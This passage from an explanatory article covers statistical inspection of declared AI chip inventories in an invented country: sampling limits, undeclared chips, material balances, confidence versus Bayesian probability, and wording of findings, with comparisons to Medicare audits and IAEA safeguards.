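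Electronic serial numbers that an operator can't alter would also expose the trick, but only if inspectors visit both sites. In the example with two mid-sized sites, each shared chip has a 1 in 50 chance of selection at each site. About four of the 10,000 would turn up in both samples, and the chance of at least one is 98 percent. But the draw includes any given pair of mid-sized sites less than 6 percent of the time, so inspectors shouldn't count on this check.

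Moving chips for innocent reasons creates the opposite error. If 0.5 percent of the listed chips change sites between the date of the list and the visit, about 5,000 chips will look missing when they are not, twice the number in the original estimate. The inspectors would find 22 or 23 such discrepancies in a sample of 4,500.

A common reference date deals with most of these errors. The declaration gives each chip's location at a fixed moment, such as midnight on June 1. Whenever the inspectors visit, they try to establish whether the chip was there at that moment. Operators log every later movement. If a sampled chip has moved since June 1, the inspectors check the log and look for the chip at its new site. They record it as present if it is there and the log is credible. A chip that arrived after June 1 can't stand in for one that was missing on that date.

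Operators keep the log themselves, and a dishonest one could invent a move to explain missing chips, so inspectors should ask for the log before they announce which sites they have drawn. A freeze on movements would be simpler to check, but it would burden a data center if the visits took more than a few days.

### Undeclared chips

An undeclared chip has an inclusion probability of zero. A chip's weight is one divided by its inclusion probability, so the weight of an undeclared chip is undefined, and no other choice of weights can bring it into the estimate. Even if the inspectors checked all 1,000,000 declared chips, they would learn nothing about a warehouse that is not on the list.

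They need a separate check of whether the list is complete. For that they estimate E, the number of chips that ought to be in the country on the reference date:

E = opening stock + production + imports − exports − scrapped chips

The difference between E and the declared total N is the estimated number of undeclared chips. Adding T, the number of missing declared chips, gives the total that nobody can account for:

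unaccounted-for chips = (E − N) + T

Nuclear inspectors calculate a balance of the same kind, called "material unaccounted for". Another such balance, which compared imports with catalogued hardware, revealed the gap at Megaspeed.

This sum counts no chip twice. A chip stolen from a declared site is in both E and N, so it cancels out of the first term and appears only in T. Padding the list with invented serial numbers raises N, which hides undeclared chips in the first term, but it also raises T by the same amount because inspectors can't find the invented chips. This leaves the sum unchanged in principle, but in practice T comes from a sample that may miss the invented chips. Where manufacturers can supply serial numbers, it is better to match them line by line against the declaration than to compare totals.

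Suppose that production and import records imply that the invented country should have 1,030,000 chips, with a standard error of 15,000. The estimated number of undeclared chips is 30,000, and with the sample's 2,400 the total is 32,400. If the errors in the records and in the sample are independent, their variances add, and the standard error of the total is

√(15,000² + 1,342²) = 15,060

Sampling contributes almost nothing to this uncertainty. Checking every declared chip would reduce the standard error only from 15,060 to 15,000, so extra effort would be better spent on the records.

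The 15,000 reflects someone's judgment about late customs entries, vague product descriptions and scrapped chips, unlike the sample's standard error, which comes from a random draw. Scrapping alone could matter, because at the US supercomputing center's replacement rate of 0.45 percent a year, a country with a million chips would replace about 4,500 annually. Each replacement shows up as an import but doesn't add to the number in use, so the balance is wrong if nobody records the chips that were removed.

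The safe way to combine two upper limits is to set each at a higher confidence level and add them. If each limit is wrong at most 2.5 percent of the time, their sum is wrong at most 5 percent of the time, even if the two errors are related. They could be related here, because someone who falsifies import records may also be hiding losses at declared sites. Adding variances doesn't work for upper limits, especially after a clean sample, when the calculated variance is zero.

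At 97.5 percent confidence, the limit for undeclared chips is 30,000 + 1.96 × 15,000 = 59,400, if the errors in the records follow a bell curve. The limit for a clean sample rises from 90,000 to about 106,000, because ten empty mid-sized sites and six empty small ones would still produce a clean sample 2.6 percent of the time. Adding the two limits gives a combined limit of about 165,000 chips. Adding the two 95 percent limits instead would give about 145,000, but would guarantee only 90 percent confidence.

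Smuggling distorts records in opposite directions in the countries that chips leave and enter. EconoTimes describes a Taiwanese indictment alleging that 74 of 130 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips entered China. If each server held eight chips and no export record showed them leaving, Taiwan's E would be 592 chips too high and China's would be 592 too low. A balance would therefore show a gap in the country the chips left but not in the one that received them.

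An importing country's customs data might not list falsely labeled chips as AI chips. In a Houston case that EconoTimes also covers, prosecutors allege that a US warehouse removed Nvidia's markings and relabeled the goods with a brand that doesn't exist. Manufacturers' sales records would still include such chips, so inspectors should compare those records with the customs data before relying on either.

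The Commerce Department announced on November 16, 2026, that exports of advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil would need licenses unless the buyer has its headquarters in the United States. Inspectors would then have license files as another record of shipments to compare with a declaration. The files would not cover exports to American cloud companies, which may own many of the chips in those countries.

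Inspectors can also draw buildings at random from a utility's list of large electricity users, as in Parshall's search for hidden clusters. The undeclared chips inside then have a known chance of selection, so the Horvitz-Thompson estimator works for them too. The estimate still leaves out chips that are in storage or run on a private generator.

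## How to word the finding

After a clean sample in the invented country, the inspectors can report an upper limit of 90,000 missing chips at 95 percent confidence. The sample alone can't support the claim that there is a 95 percent probability that no more than 90,000 are missing, although many readers would interpret the limit that way.

### Confidence is not probability

The 95 percent figure means that if noticeably more than 90,000 chips had been missing, from any combination of sites, the inspectors would have had less than a 5 percent chance of finding every chip they looked for. This is different from the probability governments usually want to know, which is how likely it is that so many chips are missing, given that the inspectors found every chip they looked for.

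The two probabilities can be very different. A fair coin has a 3 percent chance of landing heads five times in a row. Someone who sees this with a coin from their own pocket doesn't conclude that the coin is 97 percent likely to be two-headed, because two-headed coins are rare.

Auditors of Medicare, the US public health insurance program mainly for people over 65, have to explain the same idea. *Updates of Chapters 4 and 8 in Publication (Pub.) 100-08* (2023), from CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, correctly describes 90 percent coverage as a lower limit that is "below the true overpayment in 90 percent of audits." *A Study of Contractor Consistency in Reviewing Extrapolated Overpayments*, a trade column from RACmonitor, explains a 90 percent interval by imagining 100 samples, 90 of which would have a "true average" between two fixed numbers. This is wrong because the true average is the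 same whichever sample the auditors draw, and only the interval changes.

The IAEA's safeguards glossary (2022) uses a common shorthand when it says that the true value lies within three standard deviations of the measured one "with 99.73% confidence". Unlike a statistician, a foreign minister may not know how to interpret this.

### What a probability statement needs

To get a probability, someone has to state how likely the losses were before the inspection. This is called a prior. Suppose there are only two possibilities, that nothing is missing or that an operator has emptied nine mid-sized sites. A clean sample is certain in the first case and has a 5.2 percent chance in the second. If the prior chance of the second was 10 percent, Bayes' rule gives

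(0.10 × 0.052) / (0.10 × 0.052 + 0.90 × 1) = 0.006

so the clean sample lowers the chance from 10 percent to about 0.6 percent. The table repeats the calculation for other priors and for fewer empty sites.

| Mid-sized sites that may be empty | Chance of a clean sample if they are | After a clean sample, if the prior was 1% | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 75% | 0.8% | 7.7% | 43% | 87% |
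| Four | 30% | 0.3% | 3.2% | 23% | 73% |
| Nine | 5.2% | 0.05% | 0.6% | 5.0% | 32% |

If the prior probability that nine sites are empty is 50 percent, a clean sample lowers it to 5 percent, so the usual misreading of the confidence level happens to be right. For a government that was 90 percent sure of cheating, the probability is still almost one in three. The first row matters more in practice, because a clean sample hardly changes anyone's opinion about whether a single site is empty.

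Suppose an analyst gives an 80 percent chance that nothing is missing, a 10 percent chance that one site is empty and a 10 percent chance that nine are. After a clean sample, the chance that any site is empty falls from 20 percent to about 9 percent, and almost all of that 9 percent is the chance that only one is empty. A real prior would have to cover every pattern of losses, including partial ones.

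### Priors between rival states

Governments have to decide whether to trust a declaration, and a confidence limit doesn't measure how likely the declaration is to be false. They will combine the inspection result with their suspicions anyway. If they do so openly, others can check the arithmetic and challenge the prior. Without a prior, a country with a long record of cooperation gets the same limit for the same inspection result as one that has been caught hiding chips.

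But rivals won't agree on a prior. If one government starts with a 50 percent probability that nine sites are empty and another starts with 1 percent, a clean sample lowers their estimates to 5 percent and 0.05 percent, which still differ by a factor of almost 100. A government's prior may also depend on intelligence that it can't share, or the government may exaggerate its suspicions to get more inspections of a rival. And if the inspectorate published a 10 percent prior that a member state had emptied nine sites, the state would reasonably treat it as an accusation.

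According to the IAEA glossary, the agency's analysts work out how a country could acquire material for a weapon without judging whether it intends to. When deciding how to inspect the country, they do consider six factors specific to it, including its cooperation and the agency's past experience there. What they know about a country can therefore affect how thoroughly inspectors check it without becoming a published probability of cheating.

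For chips, the inspectorate could publish the first two columns of the table and let each government work out the rest using its own prior. The governments could then agree on how much the inspection should change their minds, even if they still disagreed about motives.

### Lower limits for accusations, upper limits for assurances

An accusation that chips are missing should be based on the lower limit, because the accused operator should get the benefit of any uncertainty. The upper limit should be used to assure people that few are missing, since they could be harmed if the assurance is wrong. For the sample with ten missing chips, Korn and Graubard's method gave a 95 percent lower limit of 630 and an upper limit of 6,300.

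Swapping the limits produces absurd claims. The upper limit is 90,000 even for a clean sample, in which inspectors found every chip they looked for, so a hostile government could announce that "up to 90,000 chips may be missing." An operator could quote the other sample's lower limit of 630 as if it were the most that could be missing.

The choice of limit also affects who benefits from a small sample. Fewer visits usually move the lower limit closer to zero, which suits an accused operator. They also raise the upper limit, so a country that wants a strong assurance has a reason to allow more visits.

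Even a high lower limit supports only the accusation that chips are missing, not that anyone diverted them.

### How Medicare auditors choose the amount to demand

Medicare auditors often review a sample of a provider's claims, estimate the total overpayment and demand repayment. Under the current rule, CMS contractors should in most situations demand the lower limit of a one-sided 90 percent confidence interval. They may demand the estimate itself if it is very precise and there are sound statistical reasons to do so. This wording took effect in a February 2023 revision of the manual, and CMS's *Updates of Chapters 4 and 8 in Publication (Pub.) 100-08* (May 2026) changed only the chapter's sections on suspending payments.

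CMS gives two reasons for using the lower limit. It favors the provider, since the demand is very likely to be less than the true overpayment. It also lets the government recover a reasonable amount without the large sample needed to defend the estimate itself.

The inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services uses a stricter standard. For its *Medicare Home Health Agency Provider Compliance Audit* of VNS Health, a home-care provider in New York, auditors sampled 100 claims from a total of 68,702 worth $192 million. They found overpayments of $12,606 on eight of the sampled claims and estimated total overpayments of about $8.66 million, with limits of $2.97 million and $14.36 million. They recommended repayment of the lower limit, and their headline finding is that VNS Health received overpayments of "at least $2,965,484".

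That figure is the lower end of a two-sided 90 percent interval, so it should be below the true total 95 percent of the time. CMS's one-sided 90 percent limit would be about $4.2 million for the same sample. The phrase "90 percent interval" is ambiguous unless the auditors say whether it is one-sided or two-sided.

VNS Health objected that the interval was unacceptably wide. HHS OIG answered that the law requires a statistically valid method, not necessarily the most precise one, and that the lower limit already accounts for the imprecision in the provider's favor. This is a good answer only if the lower limit has roughly its stated coverage, which CMS acknowledges standard methods can't guarantee in all circumstances.

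Some state programs apply the same principle. In an example from Iowa HHS's *Extrapolating Error Rate from Statistical Sampling to Larger Populations* (2023), auditors find errors in 15 percent of the sampled dollars, subtract a margin of 4.18 percentage points and apply the remaining 10.82 percent to $1.7 million in payments, so the provider owes $183,940 instead of $255,000.

If inspectors in the invented country used the normal formula, as these auditors generally do, their lower limit for the sample with ten missing chips would be about 680 under CMS's standard and 190 under the inspector general's, both far below the estimate of 2,400. CMS also counts a claim as an overpayment if the provider doesn't supply the records. An inspectorate that likewise counts chips at refused sites as missing should describe the total as chips "missing or not shown".

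### How the IAEA words its findings

The goal quantity that nuclear inspectors plan to detect is often one "significant quantity", roughly the amount of material someone would need to make a nuclear explosive, allowing for losses in processing. In the IAEA glossary, this is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235. The detection probability is the chance that inspectors draw at least one falsified item and recognize it as false.

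The glossary lists 20 percent (low), 50 percent (medium) and 90 percent (high) as common targets for this probability. According to the glossary, inspectors may achieve less than the target if their measurements don't always identify a falsified item. For chips, the same shortfall can occur if the site-level sensitivity is below 100 percent.

In the invented country, with a goal quantity of 10,000 chips, the same 24 visits have a 25 percent chance of detecting an operator who empties one mid-sized site. That is just above the IAEA's low level. To reach the high level, inspectors would need to visit 36 of the 40 mid-sized sites. The IAEA fixes the amount and solves for the detection probability. The upper limit of 90,000 chips comes from doing this in reverse, with the probability fixed at 95 percent. A government worried about one large training cluster would probably find "25 percent for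 10,000 chips" more informative than the upper limit.

The IAEA also sets deadlines for its detection goals. The IAEA (2025) reported reminding Iran that its goal was to detect the diversion of one significant quantity of highly enriched uranium within one month, and that verification of the declared stock was therefore overdue. A chip count also goes out of date, since a limit for June 1 does not cover chips removed on June 2.

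The agency's conclusions about countries, by contrast, include no amount or probability. IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) refers to ascertaining that there are "no indications of the diversion of declared nuclear material". For some countries the agency draws the broader conclusion that all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities, which also requires it to have found no indications of undeclared nuclear material or activities anywhere in the country.

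For 2024, the IAEA concluded that all nuclear material had remained in peaceful activities in 75 states. For another 92 states, it could conclude this only about declared material, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. Chip inspectors who have only sampled a declared list could at most reach a conclusion about the declared chips.

"No indications" is accurate but can sound stronger than it is. In the invented country, inspectors could truthfully report no indications of missing chips after a clean sample, even though they had a 75 percent chance of not visiting a particular empty site. IAEA conclusions draw on all the relevant information the agency has, including satellite images and trade data in some cases, so they may deserve more confidence than sampling alone justifies. An inspectorate without such information should give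 the detection probability next to the phrase.

### Successive clean rounds

Suppose the inspectors return for a second round, draw a fresh sample of sites and chips, and again find every chip. If the second draw is independent of the first and no chips moved in between, the probabilities multiply. Nine empty mid-sized sites would escape both rounds with a probability of 0.052 × 0.052, or about 0.3 percent. The largest loss that still has a 5 percent chance of escaping both is now four mid-sized sites and five small ones:

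(0.300 × 0.772)² = 0.054

The first number in the brackets is the chance that one round misses all four mid-sized sites, and the second is the chance that it misses all five small ones. The limit falls from 90,000 to about 45,000. One round with twice as many visits outside the campuses would lower it to 40,000, which is slightly better because it would not select any site twice.

The gain disappears if chips can leave or return between rounds. An operator could have every chip in place for the first round and then empty nine mid-sized sites the next day. Only the second round could detect the loss, so the limit for the second date is 90,000 again. Together, the two rounds rule out only that more than about 45,000 chips were missing on both dates.

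Moving chips among declared sites is less of a problem if the number missing stays the same. A new sample of sites has the same chance of including an empty one wherever the empty sites are, unless the operator learns the inspectors' choices early enough to fill those sites.

Inspectors can keep part of the gain by sealing the sites they visit. The IAEA uses seals and cameras to confirm that material hasn't changed since inspectors last checked it. If seals in the invented country reliably protected the 24 sites from the first round, the inspectors could use their next 20 visits outside the campuses to check new sites. An operator could still empty unsealed sites between the rounds, but a second clean round would lower the limit to about 64,000 (six mid-sized sites and four small ones). Seals would be a nuisance in a working data center, though, because technicians need to replace chips.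 At the rate of 0.45 percent a year reported for one US supercomputing center, a site with 10,000 chips would need a replacement about every eight days.

Repeated inspections can also make the actual confidence lower than the stated confidence if the inspectorate chooses which results to report. An operator with nine empty mid-sized sites has a 5.2 percent chance of passing any one round, but a 42 percent chance of passing at least one of ten. If inspectors ran up to ten rounds and published only the first clean one, the actual confidence in their "95 percent" limit would be about 58 percent.

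Publishing a limit after every round is harmless if inspectors plan to continue only while the rounds stay clean and no chips move. An operator can pass two rounds only by passing the first, so the second announcement creates no extra chance of error for the first limit. If chips can move, each year's limit is a separate claim. To be 95 percent confident that all ten limits in a decade are right, inspectors could set each at 99.5 percent confidence, which would raise the limit for a clean round from 90,000 to about 144,000.

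The same problem affects accusations, because if an inspectorate reports 95 percent lower limits for 20 countries a year, about one could be too high each year. A higher confidence level seems sensible where a mistake could start a diplomatic crisis. For its own statistical tests, the IAEA generally sets a low probability of a false alarm, such as 1 percent.

### Two model statements

The inspectors could report the sample with ten missing chips as follows:

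> On June 1, 2027, the declared inventory listed 1,000,000 AI chips at 244 sites. Inspectors visited all four campuses, ten randomly chosen sites of the 40 mid-sized ones, and ten randomly chosen sites of the 200 small ones. They looked for 4,500 randomly drawn chips across these 24 sites. Ten of those chips were missing on June 1, and rechecks ruled out clerical errors. The estimate for the whole inventory is 2,400 missing chips, and at 95 percent confidence, at least about 630 were missing. This lower limit is approximate and does not rely on an assumed maximum loss at any site. Undetected dummy chips would make it too low. The sample does not support a strong assurance about the remaining chips. If unvisited sites may be empty, and if inspectors would have noticed any deception at the sites they visited, up to about 106,000 chips could be missing outside the campuses at 95 percent confidence.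 These findings do not establish why chips are missing or whether anyone diverted them, and they do not cover undeclared chips or changes after June 1.

For a clean sample, the statement could be:

> On June 1, 2027, the declared inventory listed 1,000,000 AI chips at 244 sites. Inspectors visited all four campuses, ten of the 40 mid-sized sites and ten of the 200 small sites. They drew the mid-sized and small sites at random, then looked for 4,500 randomly drawn chips across the 24 sites and found them all. At 95 percent confidence, no more than about 90,000 listed chips were missing on June 1. This limit allows for the loss of every chip at an unvisited site. It assumes that inspectors would always notice an empty site they visited. If they would notice only 90 percent of the time, the limit is about 120,000. If one mid-sized site had lost all 10,000 of its chips, this inspection would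 have had a 25 percent chance of detecting it. The limit does not cover undeclared chips or changes after June 1.

At 95 percent confidence, the sample supports only the claim that at least 91 percent of the listed chips were present. The inspectors chose sites first, so the upper limit on missing chips is 9 percent of the list. A press office might prefer "99.9% of chips verified", but that figure probably comes from wrongly treating the clean sample as 4,500 independent draws from the national list, which gives a limit of about 660 missing chips, or 0.07 percent.

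The word "verified" is also wrong, because inspectors checked 0.45 percent of the chips and inferred the rest. "Chips" without "declared" suggests that the count covers every chip in the country. The claim also has no date or confidence level and doesn't mention deception, so readers can't tell what would make it false.

A short version can still be accurate: "Inspectors found all 4,500 chips they looked for. At 95 percent confidence, no more than about 90,000 of the million declared chips were missing on June 1, assuming nobody deceived the inspectors."
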